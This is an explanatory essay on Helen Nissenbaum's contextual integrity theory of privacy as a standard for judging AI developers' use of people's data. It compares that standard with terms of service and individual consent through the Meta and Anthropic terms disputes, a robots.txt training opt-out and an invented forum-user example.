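# Contextual integrity as a standard for AI data use

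## What is contextual integrity, and whose expectations are at stake?

Contextual integrity is a theory of privacy. Helen Nissenbaum, who works on information science at Cornell Tech, proposed it in a law review article, *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), and developed it in a book, *Privacy in Context* (2010). On this theory, privacy is the appropriate flow of personal information, and a flow is appropriate when it follows the norms of the social setting the information belongs to. For example, a doctor may pass a patient's diagnosis to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. Each disclosure adds one person who knows the diagnosis, but only the second looks like a betrayal, because it breaks the norms of medicine.

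The theory is older than today's AI systems, but it addresses a question their developers now face on a very large scale. Developers train models on text, images and records that people produced for other reasons, and the finished systems take in more personal data whenever someone uses them. If people share norms about where such information may go, developers could use those norms to judge which uses the people behind the data would consider fair.

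### Data contributors

A data contributor is a person whose writing, images, conversations or records a developer uses to train or run an AI system. Contributors differ in whom they shared information with and why. A blogger or forum user wrote for readers, usually anyone who found the page. A social media user posted photographs for friends or followers, sometimes on a public page. A chatbot user typed a question to get an answer, and the question may contain medical, legal or family matters. A patient gave information to a hospital to get treatment, and a doctor or nurse wrote most of it down. The chatbot user has an account with the developer, but the blogger may never have heard of the company.

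The contributor is not always the data subject, the person the information is about. For example, someone who asks a chatbot how to support a sister with bipolar disorder contributes the conversation, but the most sensitive information in it is about the sister, who has not consented.

Developers use this material at two points, training and deployment. In training, a developer runs a large collection of data through a model and adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. The finished model works without the original documents, though it can memorise parts of them and leak them later, as *Privacy Conductor* (2026), a paper on document retrieval, notes. In deployment, the system handles data while doing a job for someone. That data includes the user's question, any attached files and, in many systems, documents the software fetches from an outside store to help with the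 answer. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (Ganesh, More and colleagues, 2026) covers only what users send to a model, which it calls prompt privacy, and treats the extraction of training data as a separate problem.

The same message to a chatbot can serve different people in deployment and in training. The company receives the message in order to answer it, which helps the person who wrote it. It may then keep the message and train a later model on it for the benefit of the company and its future users.

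"Fair use" here means a use that the contributor considers fair, not the defence in American copyright law that permits some copying without the copyright holder's permission. A use can be fair in one sense but not the other. A novelist may think it unfair that a company trained on her books even if a court finds the copying lawful, and a blogger may be content with copying that infringes copyright.

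### Privacy in public

Nissenbaum developed contextual integrity in response to surveillance in places where nobody can claim to be hidden. Nissenbaum (1998) traces the idea of "privacy in public" to a 1997 paper. The 2004 article returned to it because the prominent theories of privacy gave unsatisfactory answers about closed-circuit cameras, shoppers' loyalty cards and biometric systems, which often record things that other people could already see. People objected to data brokers gathering facts about their shopping, even though defenders of such practices argued that shoppers had no privacy interest in what others could see in their trolleys, as Nissenbaum (2019) recalls in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*.

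Toll roads are one of the clearer examples, because electronic tags leave drivers as visible as before but change what kind of information is collected, who receives it and on what terms they hold it. *Privacy in Context*, a short essay by Nissenbaum that shares its title with the book, considers the claim that the tags pose no new threat because drivers are already out in public. A toll collector who took cash did not know who the driver was, and would briefly remember at most a colour or a type of car. An electronic tag sends the vehicle's identity to a central database that holds credit card details and past journeys. The record is permanent, and many people besides the collector can access it.

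The same reasoning applies to scraping, the automated copying of web pages, which is one way to assemble training data. Clearview AI, which supplies face recognition to American police forces, scraped over 30 billion photographs from social media and other public websites, and its privacy policy describes them as publicly available. The 2010 book states the general principle that "public" is not synonymous with "up for grabs". Nissenbaum's lecture *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2025) discusses Clearview and likens the view that anything goes with unsecured data to taking things from an unlocked house.

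The 2004 article divided social life into many spheres rather than into private and public. It drew on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's argument that different social goods, such as money, public office and medical care, should each be distributed by their own principles. Nissenbaum treated information similarly. No part of life lies outside the norms of information flow. Zimmer (2005) points out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, a commentary on the article, that it is out of place to ask a stranger's name even in the crowds of Times Square.

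### Contexts and their norms

A context, in Nissenbaum's sense, is a social sphere such as health care, education, family life or the marketplace. It has roles (physician, patient, receptionist), activities (examinations, blood tests), norms of behaviour, and purposes. The purposes do most to define a context. In the essay on toll roads, Nissenbaum imagines a visitor from outer space whose audience back home can't make sense of a report that describes everything people do in a hospital but leaves out that the place exists to relieve illness.

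The word "context" also has looser meanings. In 2012 the Obama White House proposed a consumer privacy bill of rights, under which companies would use personal data in ways consistent with the context in which people had provided it. In *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, Nissenbaum (2015) found four readings of "context" in the surrounding debate: a technical platform, an industry, a company's business model, and a social sphere. If context means the business model, a company determines what its users may expect when it decides how to make money, so the principle does not constrain companies. Nissenbaum argued that only the social sphere gives a standard that departs from business as usual.

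On this view, a chatbot is a platform, not a context, and people bring matters to it from many contexts. Ganesh and colleagues observe that a single system now corrects grammar and gives medical and legal guidance, which tempts designers to protect everything in the same way. Of the 31 papers on prompt privacy they reviewed, more than three quarters proposed protections for all uses alike. They also looked at 11 publicly available privacy tools and found none for a specialised setting.

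Informational norms are a context's shared rules about which flows of information are appropriate. Some have the force of law, and many are tacit. An interviewer for a bank job should not ask whether the candidate is married, but the question is ordinary on a date. Norms do not always match the law. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) note in *Position* that photographing someone on a train may be legal and still violate that person's privacy.

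In 2004 Nissenbaum sorted these norms into two kinds. Norms of appropriateness covered what people may reveal in a setting, and norms of distribution covered who may pass it on. Zimmer explains that friendship needs both, since friends tell each other almost anything but should not repeat it to a third person. Later attempts to write the theory in a formal language showed that the two kinds worked the same way, and Nissenbaum merged them into one kind with five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the data subject, the information type and the transmission principle.

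The transmission principle, the least familiar of the five parameters, is the condition under which information passes from one party to another. Suppose you apply for a mortgage and sign a waiver that lets the bank obtain your credit report. You are the data subject, the credit bureau is the sender, the bank is the recipient, the contents of the report are the information type, and "with the subject's signed waiver" is the transmission principle. Other principles include confidentiality, payment, legal duty, a judge's warrant and reciprocity, where each side learns about the other. Consent is just one of these principles, so Nissenbaum thinks people who equate privacy with control over one's own information mistake a part for the whole.

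For example, a patient describes their own illness to a doctor, in confidence, to get treatment. Each row below changes one parameter and keeps the others the same.

| Parameter | Original flow | The change | Likely judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | The patient | The patient's employer tells the doctor | Suspect, except perhaps in an emergency |
| Recipient | The doctor | The patient has to tell a prospective employer | Inappropriate |
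| Data subject | The patient | The patient describes a neighbour's illness | Usually inappropriate, unless it bears on the patient's own care |
| Information type | Symptoms and medical history | The doctor asks about salary and investments | Out of place, though normal with a financial adviser |
| Transmission principle | In confidence | The doctor is free to sell what the patient says | A serious breach |

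In the last row, the same patient tells the same doctor the same thing, yet the flow is still inappropriate. A rule based only on how sensitive the information is, or only on who receives it, would miss this. Real controversies often involve several parameters at once. When the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data that Facebook had gathered, people objected to the lack of consent and, Nissenbaum notes, to Cambridge Analytica as a recipient.

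Anupam Datta, a computer scientist who worked with Nissenbaum on formal versions of the theory, has urged adding a sixth parameter, how the recipient uses the information, because American privacy rules for health and finance mention use so often. In 2019 Nissenbaum was "increasingly persuaded", partly because one company can get another's data simply by buying that company. The proposal matters for AI training because when a chatbot company trains on conversations it already holds, the sender, recipient, subject and information type may all stay the same while the use changes. An analyst who keeps to five parameters has to put that change into the transmission principle, for instance by saying that the user sent the message on condition that it be used to produce an answer.

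### When a flow breaks a norm

An analyst applying contextual integrity first compares a new practice with existing norms and then, where necessary, evaluates it morally. For the comparison, the analyst identifies the context, fills in the five parameters and looks for the entrenched norms, those that people in the context already live by. If the practice changes the actors, the information type or the transmission principle, Nissenbaum calls it a prima facie (apparent) violation. Examples would be a priest revealing a confession to a third party, or the United States Census Bureau giving its raw data to the immigration authorities.

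There may also be no norm to apply. An online guide to the method, Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider's *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, lists three possible results of the comparison: the flow conforms to a norm, it breaches one, or it falls into a gap that no norm covers. The analysis ends if the flow conforms, and otherwise moves on to the moral evaluation. Gaps matter for technologies that create flows nobody could have imagined when the norms formed, and these arguably include some kinds of AI training.

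Without the moral evaluation the theory would condemn every departure from custom, good or bad. The evaluation has three layers:

- the interests of the people affected, including who gains, who loses and how power shifts between them;
- wider moral and political values, such as fairness, autonomy and democracy;
- the purposes and values of the context itself.

The last of these sets contextual integrity apart from an ordinary weighing of harms and benefits. Doctors in many places must report certain diseases to public health officials, which breaks the norm of confidentiality. Nissenbaum's 2010 book accepts this exception because reporting supports the values of health care, rather than because other people's interests outweigh the patient's. Disclosure to employers breaks the same norm but fails this test, since patients who feared it might lie to their doctors or stay away, harming their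 own health and other people's. Whether a vote should be secret also depends on its purpose. Citizens vote in secret so that nobody can bully or bribe them, while legislators vote in the open because they have to answer for their votes.

Contextual integrity favours entrenched norms by default, so anyone who defends a new practice has to show that it is morally better. Nissenbaum argues that settled norms deserve this presumption because they already represent a compromise among many interests, but she concedes that critics may see them as reflecting only the preferences of the powerful.

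Of the two stages, shared norms are the better guide to what contributors consider fair, because they are close to what people in the context actually think. The moral evaluation can depart from those views, since the contributor's preference is one of several interests considered. For example, a rule on disease reporting could pass even if the patients under it resent it. A developer who applied the whole theory faithfully might therefore use data in a way that is justified but that some contributors still dislike.

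### What it means to expect something

Nissenbaum describes the right to privacy as a right to live in a world where our expectations about information flow "are, for the most part, met". But "expectation" can mean either what a person believes will happen to their data (a predictive expectation) or what they believe may rightly be done with it (a normative expectation).

Suppose someone talks to a chatbot about a miscarriage. She has read about the industry and assumes the company will keep the conversation and train on it, but she thinks it shouldn't. If the company does, it acts as she predicted but still wrongs her by her own standards. Conversely, a patient with tuberculosis may be surprised to learn that the doctor has to notify the health authorities, but think it right after hearing why.

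Some survey evidence suggests that people distinguish between what should happen to their data and what they think will happen. A participant interviewed for an earlier study had complained that "expect" was hard to answer because it could refer to what websites should do or to what they were already doing. *Types of Privacy Expectations* (2020), a study from the Technical University of Munich, followed this up by surveying 1,249 American adults in August 2017. Participants imagined that their bank collected records of their visits to health websites to identify their financial needs. They rated from 0 to 10 how much they agreed that they wanted this, that they thought the bank would do it, that they deserved it, and that they would tolerate it if it had to happen.

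Hardly anyone liked the idea, and the median rating was 0 on all four statements. Among the 1,038 participants whose numerical ratings the researchers compared, average agreement was 1.48 for the prediction that the bank would collect the data, 0.91 for deserving it and 0.84 for wanting it. Both differences from the prediction were small but statistically significant. The researchers had deliberately chosen a case in which few people would either want or foresee the practice, which left little room for a gap.

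The "don't know" answers may be the more useful result. About 12% of participants could not say what the bank would do, while only 4% to 5% could not say what they wanted, deserved or would tolerate. People apparently need to know much less about banks to judge a practice than to predict it. That is encouraging for consulting data contributors, most of whom know little about how developers train models. The study is weaker at separating what people think is right from what they would like. "I deserve that my bank collect my health-related browsing activity" is an odd sentence to agree or disagree with, and the ratings for deserving and wanting did not differ significantly.

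Contextual integrity depends on normative expectations, which concern how information should be used, rather than on predictions of how it will be used. If predictions set the standard, a company could make almost any practice acceptable by doing it openly until everybody expected it. It is harder to say whether long habit also weakens people's sense of what is right. Even a sincere normative expectation does not settle whether a practice is acceptable, since Nissenbaum allows that some expectations do not deserve to be met. The purpose of the moral evaluation is to identify which ones.

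Two alternative standards for AI developers, terms of service and individual consent, are far more common in practice than contextual integrity. Under terms of service, a use of someone's data is acceptable if the company's published terms permit it. Under individual consent, a use is acceptable if the company told the person about it and the person agreed or did not opt out. Under contextual integrity, a use is acceptable if the information flows according to the norms of the context it came from, or if the interests, values and purposes at stake justify departing from those norms.

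## What do terms of service and individual consent settle?

AI developers often justify using someone's data by citing their terms of service, the person's agreement, or both, since a single click on "Accept" can count as either. But a person may be subject to terms she would never have chosen, so the terms can apply without her real agreement.

### The case for each standard

Terms of service are more definite than social norms. An engineer who wants to know whether last month's conversations may go into a training run can look up the answer, whereas many norms are tacit and reasonable people read them differently. Terms are also easy to apply, because one document covers millions of accounts and the company doesn't have to find out what each account holder thinks. A published term binds the company as well as the user. In Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025),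 the developer of the chatbot Claude promised not to train future models on conversations that users had deleted. If Anthropic trained on them anyway, a user could hold it to that promise without having to work out what is appropriate in a conversation about debt or divorce.

The case for consent begins with the fact that people want different things. One novelist would be glad to have her prose shape a model that millions of people use, while another would hate the idea. A patient with a rare disease may want every laboratory to study his records, while his brother with the same disease wants nobody to see them. A shared norm applies the same rule to all of them, but consent lets each person decide. Consent also makes some violations easy to recognise. If a user switches off training and the company trains on her conversations anyway, we can see that it has wronged her without analysing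 the context.

Another advantage of consent is that a contributor's considered yes or no is about the most direct evidence a developer could have of what that contributor thinks is fair. A developer who relies on contextual integrity has to infer the answer from norms that the contributor may not share.

### Meta's commercial terms

A dispute in the autumn of 2026 over Meta's terms for businesses tested how much a company can settle by publishing terms. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, planned to introduce new commercial terms for business accounts on 30 October. The terms authorised Meta's software to crawl web pages associated with a business account, according to Ortutay and Ciobanu's Associated Press report, *Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping* (2026). Meta could use what it found to "provide, develop, improve, research, train, and maintain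 the integrity of" its products, as quoted in Cole's *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta's New AI Training Terms. Now, They're On Pause* (2026). A newspaper with a Facebook page would have given Meta permission to use the newspaper's website, without payment and with no way to refuse. Norway's newspaper association thought the clause could cover every Norwegian business with a Facebook or Instagram page, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Leaves Commercial Terms Rollout Date Open as Norwegian Court Pauses Changes* (2026).

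The backlash began after the Nieman Journalism Lab at Harvard asked three legal experts to review the text and reported that Meta could use the new terms to argue that it may scrape news sites and train AI products on them. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, wrote on 16 October that the update had nothing to do with scraping news sites. He said it was meant for collecting accurate information about products for sale on other companies' websites, which Meta uses when it recommends content and advertisements. Maria Pallante, who heads the Association of American Publishers, argued that by writing the clause, Meta had implicitly accepted that it needed permission to use creative works, and that it was now using its market power to compel that permission.

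Meta then moved the start date to 20 November after discussions with the British competition regulator. It also removed the word "train" and limited the permitted uses to "advertising and business products". Cole (2026), in *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*, judged that the remaining words still gave Meta plenty of room to scrape data to develop its products.

On 28 October the Oslo District Court granted Norwegian media companies a temporary injunction, suspending the new terms in Norway until the court could assess them fully. The companies' trade association, MBL, announced the ruling in *Norwegian Media Companies Prevail in Court Against Meta* (2026), and its chair said the court had agreed that Meta was dominant in the market and that the terms were unreasonable. According to the British regulator, the CMA (2026), Meta announced the same day that it was pausing the terms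 everywhere, although most news of the pause appeared in the first week of November. Meta then told businesses that the changes would not take effect on 20 November and that the existing terms remained in force.

The CMA still opened a formal investigation on 30 October. It is investigating whether Meta holds a dominant position in a British market and, if so, whether its existing or revised terms abuse that position (*Suspected abuse of a dominant position in relation to Meta's commercial terms*, 2026). The CMA expects to gather evidence until January 2027 and has made no finding against Meta.

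Nobody in this dispute accused Meta of breaking its terms. The critics objected to the terms themselves, so they must have been judging them by some other standard. Hardly anyone thinks that published terms decide what is fair. If they did, using a newspaper's website to train a model would have become fair on 30 October, or on 20 November once Meta moved the date, and its fairness would have become doubtful again when Meta deleted a word.

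The dispute also weakens the claim that terms are definite. Meta read its clause as a rule about product listings, while the legal experts read it as a licence to train AI. Even after the rewording, the British regulator was concerned that Meta could use publishers' content to develop its AI features. People can learn from a broad clause that the company has discretion, but not how it will use it. This is a problem even for predictive expectations, the one kind that terms of service should serve well.

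The case is weaker evidence about the views of ordinary data contributors. The most prominent objectors were businesses that wanted to be paid and to avoid a new competitor, and the legal proceedings were largely about market power rather than norms of information flow. Private users of Facebook and Instagram were already subject to a similar rule, since Meta can use their public posts for training. These users have no equivalent of the Norwegian publishers' trade association, whose member newspapers account for about 97% of the country's newspaper circulation.

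After the pause, the Norwegian publishers made three demands that together describe what they would count as proper consent. They wanted Meta to respect a publisher's refusal to be scraped, to use journalism in AI products only under a separate, voluntary and paid agreement, and not to push publishers who declined the new terms to the margins of its platforms.

### Anthropic's consumer terms

Anthropic offered its users more of a choice when it changed its consumer terms on 28 August 2025. It asked each user whether it could train models on their chats and coding sessions. The change applied to the free plan and the two paid plans for individuals, but not to organisations using Claude under commercial terms. Existing users at first had until 28 September to decide, and Anthropic later extended the deadline to 8 October. After that date they had to answer before they could keep using Claude,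 but they could answer either way.

The user's answer also determined how long Anthropic kept the data. If a user allowed training, the company would keep new and resumed conversations for five years. Otherwise, its existing 30-day limit still applied.

Anthropic presented all this as the user's choice, but the default was the option the company preferred. The law firm Goldfarb's note to clients, *Updates to Anthropic's Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), explained that Anthropic could now train on users' conversations unless they opted out. ICAI's *Anthropic's Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default* describes the window that existing users saw, which had a prominent "Accept" button for the new terms and, in smaller type, a "Help improve Claude" switch that was already on.

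Suppose two people pressed that button. One read the notice, thought it reasonable to help improve a tool she liked, and left the switch on. The other had a deadline and just wanted to close the window. Anthropic's records would look the same for both, although only the first person decided to share her data. If the switch had been off by default, turning it on would have been evidence of a decision. The company would presumably have received less data, which it argued would make its models better at coding and reasoning and its safety systems less likely to flag harmless conversations. Those benefits are a reason to want people's agreement, but they don't show that people agreed.

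Anthropic is not unusual here. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, notes in *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026) that many AI tools by default collect data about how people use them, and it explains how to turn this off.

### Four problems with consent

A company can easily change its defaults, but other problems are harder to fix. People do not read policies, and would not learn enough if they did. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, argued that clearer policies cannot rescue notice and consent, because that model requires a person to understand every fact relevant to the choice when making an agreement with one company. For AI training, some of those facts do not exist yet. Neither a user who agreed to five years of retention in 2025 nor the developer could know what the models of 2029 would be able to do, who would use them,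 or whether one of them would repeat a passage from the user's conversation.

The number of consent decisions makes this problem worse. The legal scholar Daniel Solove calls the consent model "privacy self-management" and argues that it fails even for well-informed and rational people. Too many organisations collect data for anyone to deal with each one, and much of the harm arises only when somebody combines data from several sources. Working out what Meta's clause might permit took three legal experts, and a bakery with an Instagram page does not have that kind of help.

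In 2011, Nissenbaum proposed setting consent against a background of substantive norms for each context, which would limit what websites may collect, whom they may share it with and on what conditions. Consent to surgery works in roughly this way. Few patients understand everything on the form they sign, but their consent is still meaningful because law and professional ethics have already ruled out most of the terms a surgeon might otherwise include, leaving options that are all at least defensible. An internet user who clicks "Accept" has much less of this protection, so their consent has to justify far more of what the website does with their data.

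Companies also bundle the choice with access to a service. Anthropic made people choose before they could continue, but it let them continue after saying no. Meta's commercial terms would have made permission to crawl a condition of having a business account. The argument that nobody has to use a service has some force when the company is small and the market is crowded. It is much weaker if a business would lose touch with its customers by leaving Facebook, which is why the regulator is asking about dominance. Bundling also occurs in consumer products. According to *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (HmbBfDI, 2025), from Hamburg's data protection authority, Meta let European users object when it began training on their public posts in May 2025, but it offered no such option for conversations with its chatbot, so anyone who talked to the chatbot contributed to training.

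A third difficulty is that one person's consent often covers information about somebody else. The user who asks a chatbot about her sister's bipolar disorder can choose whether the conversation is used for training, but nobody asks the sister. The HmbBfDI similarly warned Facebook and Instagram users that objecting to AI training does not protect photographs of them that other people have posted. Whether Meta uses those photographs depends on whether the people who posted them have also objected, and the authority could only suggest asking them to object or delete the pictures. A newspaper that accepted Meta's commercial terms would likewise have been deciding for its freelance writers, the readers who comment and the people it interviews.

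Asking everyone mentioned in a conversation for consent would be impractical, since a single conversation may mention a dozen people who have never heard of the developer. In practice, their protection comes from limits on what the company does with the data after the user has agreed. Anthropic, for instance, promised to use automated tools to filter out or obscure sensitive data and not to sell users' data to third parties. These are the kind of substantive rules Nissenbaum had in mind, and they protect the sister whatever setting the user chooses.

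The last problem is withdrawing consent. A person who consents can normally change her mind, and in deployment a company can often respect that. If an AI system looks up documents in an outside store, the company can delete a document and the system will stop finding it. Removing data after training is harder because no part of the finished model corresponds to one person's posts. The HmbBfDI told users in 2025 that an objection works only for future training, since current technology could not remove the influence of data that Meta had already used. The sure remedy is to retrain the model from scratch without the data, which is extremely expensive for a large model. Similarly, Anthropic's users can change the setting at any time, but ICAI points out that this affects only later conversations.

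Consent to something irreversible can still have value, as when people donate kidneys or publish memoirs. But the more permanent a decision is, the more care people usually expect from whoever asks for it. Hospitals explain a kidney donation at length and give the donor time to reconsider. Permission to train a model cannot be undone after training either, yet a company can obtain it through a default setting the user never changed. The company also has to ask before training, when the user knows least about what the model will become.

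### The web opt-out signal

Many data contributors are never offered a consent setting. A blogger or a photographer, for example, may have no account with the developer whose software copies their pages. Their closest equivalent to a consent form is robots.txt, a text file in which a website's operator lists the pages that automated crawlers should not visit. Until recently, an operator who objected to AI training had to name each company's crawler separately and keep the list up to date.

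On 30 October 2026 a technical lead at Anthropic, Kevin Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, proposed a single entry that every developer could recognise. Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, reproduces an example from the proposal:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The first line marks the entry as a preference about AI training rather than an instruction to one crawler. The second line opts the whole site out, and the last makes an exception for the press kit.

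Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all said they would support the signal, but on different schedules. Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* that Anthropic was already introducing it in early November, OpenAI promised to follow within months and Google in 2027, and Meta made no commitment. Kelley submitted the proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, but the IETF has not endorsed it. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, thinks the signal could still become the usual way to refuse training because the companies behind it are so large.

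The signal covers less than its publicity might suggest. Its definition of AI training comes from a separate IETF draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026). There, AI training means using a file to change the learned parameters of a generative model, which produces text, images or other content. The draft puts other uses into separate categories or leaves them out.

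| What happens to a web page | Category in the draft vocabulary | Does a "no training" entry cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| A developer trains a chatbot's model on it | AI training | Yes |
| A developer trains a model that only classifies or ranks things | None | No |
| A chatbot fetches it to answer somebody's question | AI use | No |
| A search engine lists it with a link | Search | No |
| A user pastes its text into a chatbot | None | No |

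Companies may go further than the proposal. At Google, the entry will also stop Gemini models from consulting a page while they answer a question, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*. Microsoft is giving publishers a separate setting for that use, but warns that refusing it could make them less visible in AI products. The same entry may therefore refuse different uses, depending on which company's crawler reads it. Cooper regrets that the proposal has no matching entry for search, because many publishers would like to allow search but refuse training.

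The signal is also only a request. Keller and Thomson state that whoever receives a preference may choose whether to follow it, and OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* describes the joint effort as voluntary. Most of the largest American and European model developers do face some outside pressure, because they have signed a European Union code of practice that commits them to respect machine-readable preferences. Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that works with online publishers, called the signal "window dressing", pointing out that the supporting companies have not promised to stop buying material from other firms that scrape the web or using public collections such as Common Crawl.

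A low share of requests for robots.txt does not show whether a crawler follows the file's instructions. ScalePost, a firm that tracks AI crawlers on more than 50 publishers' sites, counted roughly a billion requests from the four companies in 30 days, of which only 0.15% were for robots.txt. But a crawler doesn't need to fetch the file again before every page, so one would expect a low share even from a crawler that obeyed every line.

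The more basic limitation for data contributors is that only the person or company that runs a website can edit its robots.txt file. A blogger with her own site can refuse on her own behalf, but a forum user depends on the forum's owner, and somebody who posts photographs on a social network depends on the network. Keller and Thomson write that a preference in robots.txt implies only that a server is its source, and that the operator could be expressing its own wishes, somebody else's or a mixture. OpenAI acknowledged in an earlier statement on data and AI that many creators do not control the websites where their work appears, and that other people quote, remix and repost it. A poem may still enter a training set through a fan's page after its author has opted out on her own site.

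Owners and contributors can have sharply different interests. On a forum for people with a chronic illness, members might describe their symptoms and medicines to help one another, and the owner might add the "no training" entry. The members may be relieved. But the same draft vocabulary notes that a private contract permitting a use would probably override the public preference, so the owner could keep the entry and sell a developer a licence to all the posts. The entry would then have strengthened the owner's bargaining position without helping the members. Or some members might gladly help to train a medical model while the owner refuses for everybody.

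Website owners could better reflect contributors' wishes within the existing rules. Kelley's proposal ties preferences to particular paths on a website, so a forum that gave each member a separate set of pages could ask members what they wanted and write the file accordingly. That would bring the owner's signal closer to the contributors' consent, but it would not help with posts about other people or discussions in which many members share a page.

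Some site owners state no preference, probably because they have never heard of robots.txt. Keller and Thomson classify a missing preference as "unknown" and take no position on what a developer should do about it. Alex Springer, of the publishers' coalition SPUR, reads Kelley's proposal as treating training as permitted unless a site refuses. If that reading is right, developers will take the lack of a stated preference on an abandoned blog as permission. This is much weaker evidence of agreement than a user leaving a switch untouched, because the user at least had the question on her screen.

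### Consent as one condition among several

Under contextual integrity, consent is one transmission principle among several, and it matters where the norms of the context call for it. In the United States, an employer needs a job applicant's written permission to obtain their credit report, but a doctor can report a case of tuberculosis without the patient's agreement. An employer who asks job applicants to consent to handing over their medical records is wrong to ask, even if an applicant signs.

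The theory also requires an analyst to specify whose consent is at issue. Describing the opt-out signal in terms of "publishers' choices" makes it easy to miss the difference between a site's owner and the people who wrote its content. An analyst who has to identify the sender, the recipient and the data subject will notice that the owner of a patients' forum is not one of the people whose illnesses the posts describe. The forum's norms might let the owner decide about advertising or backups but still require the members' own agreement before their posts go to an AI developer.

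A defender of consent can fairly answer some of these objections, because much of the evidence above concerns consent done badly. A developer could leave the training setting off by default, ask about training separately from the terms of service, keep data for a shorter time and ask again before each new model. The Norwegian publishers' demands show what such an agreement might look like between businesses. Anthropic serves people who refuse to let it train on their data, which shows that a chatbot company need not make training a condition of access.

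Individual consent also matters for people whose views are unusual. Shared norms are by definition what most people in a context accept. A standard based on what poets generally think gives little help to a poet who finds it repugnant that any machine should learn from her work. A right to refuse protects her even if few people agree with her.

A defender of consent can also object that the developer would often be the one applying the norms, and it has an interest in finding that its plans fit the context. A company can persuade itself that the norms of online conversation allow what it wants to do, but it is much harder to misread a user's choice to switch training off. This seems the best reason to keep a right of refusal even under a standard based on norms.

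These answers give weaker support to the idea that a recorded "yes" makes a use fair. Better settings give no choice to the sister, the friend in the photograph or the author of a reposted poem, and they cannot remove anything from a trained model. A refusal is also better evidence of a decision than an agreement is. Someone who goes through the settings to turn training off has almost certainly decided against it, while someone who appears to have agreed may have decided, been in a hurry or had no alternative. A developer therefore needs a standard other than consent to judge whether a use is fair to people who clicked past the notice or never received one.

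## How does contextual integrity judge the use of people's data for training?

Many of the people whose writing trains AI models wrote it before anyone could have asked them about training. The following example applies the whole analysis to one such person. The woman and the forum are invented.

In 2016 a woman called Rosa posts on a public forum for people with Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel. Under a username, she writes that her medicine has stopped working and that she has missed two weeks of work without telling her manager why. She asks what other members did in her position, and several reply. Anyone can read the thread without an account. In 2023 an AI developer's crawler copies the whole forum, and the developer uses the text, along with billions of other pages, to train a general-purpose language model.

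| Parameter | Original flow, 2016 | Training flow, 2023 | Changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Rosa | The forum's website, at the crawler's request | Yes |
| Recipient | Other patients, their relatives and anyone else who finds the thread | The developer and, indirectly, the model's users | Yes |
| Data subject | Rosa | Rosa | No |
| Information type | Symptoms, medicine, trouble at work | The same | No |
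| Transmission principle | Offered in exchange for advice, so that members can help one another | Copied automatically, without notice and with nothing in return | Yes |

Nissenbaum describes recipients by the role in which they act, so it matters whether someone is a doctor and not simply "Person A". The readers Rosa had in mind were people who knew about Crohn's disease or had to live with it. The developer is therefore a different kind of recipient, though it could object that "anyone who finds the thread" includes a company with a crawler. Search engines also copied the forum in 2016, but members had a reason to welcome them because they brought in other patients, which the developer's crawler doesn't do.

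### Which norms apply to a public post?

Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) argue in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* that publicly accessible text is often not meant for the public. Some of it is put online against the subject's wishes, such as a company's leaked emails or a stranger's address published to harass them. Some people make posts public by mistake. Others later delete or correct what they wrote, but a model trained on the earlier version can retain it. Even when people publish information deliberately, they usually do so for a limited purpose. One person put their name, address and phone number on the programming site GitHub as contact information, and researchers later extracted those details from a language model.

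Brown and colleagues also reject the idea that information stops being private once enough people know it. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about offshore companies, for a year before publishing anything. One person may confide something only to close friends, while another shares the same thing with a whole support forum. Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models only on text that people explicitly produced for public use.

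That rule is hard to apply to Rosa's post. She wanted strangers to read it because the people around her couldn't answer her question. Her post qualifies if "public use" means that anyone may read the text. But if it means that anyone may use the text for any purpose, now or later, very little of what people wrote online in 2016 qualifies, apart from texts such as encyclopaedia articles. Contextual integrity avoids some of this difficulty because it relies on the forum's shared norms, not on what Rosa privately intended. It also lets a developer depart from those norms for a good enough reason, which Brown and colleagues' rule does not.

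A developer has to study patients' forums as well as AI to find the relevant norms. *Technology as uncharted territory* (Mussgnug, 2024) argues that much of AI ethics wrongly treats AI as new moral ground that needs its own principles. One review found 200 documents proposing such principles. But medicine, education and journalism already have norms that people worked out over a long time, often after something had gone badly wrong. Treating AI as a separate moral domain lets developers regard those norms as optional until somebody "translates" them. Mussgnug thinks the norms apply from the start, and that anyone who departs from them must justify doing so.

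Mental health chatbots offer something comparable to therapy, but many of their makers share what users disclose with other companies, including for targeted marketing. Objecting to this doesn't require a new principle of AI ethics, because therapists already have a duty of confidentiality, and people who turn to a chatbot for the same kind of help have reason to expect something similar.

Mussgnug's reply to the problem of general-purpose models covers only part of Rosa's case. Mussgnug argues that a model used in schools, clinics and banks should respect the norms of each, just as a person behaves differently at work, at church and among friends. But a developer could follow the norms of every place where the model is used and still ignore the norms of the places its training data came from. The underlying argument extends to those places too. If members of a forum share norms about what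 readers may do with their stories, those norms still apply when a new kind of reader arrives.

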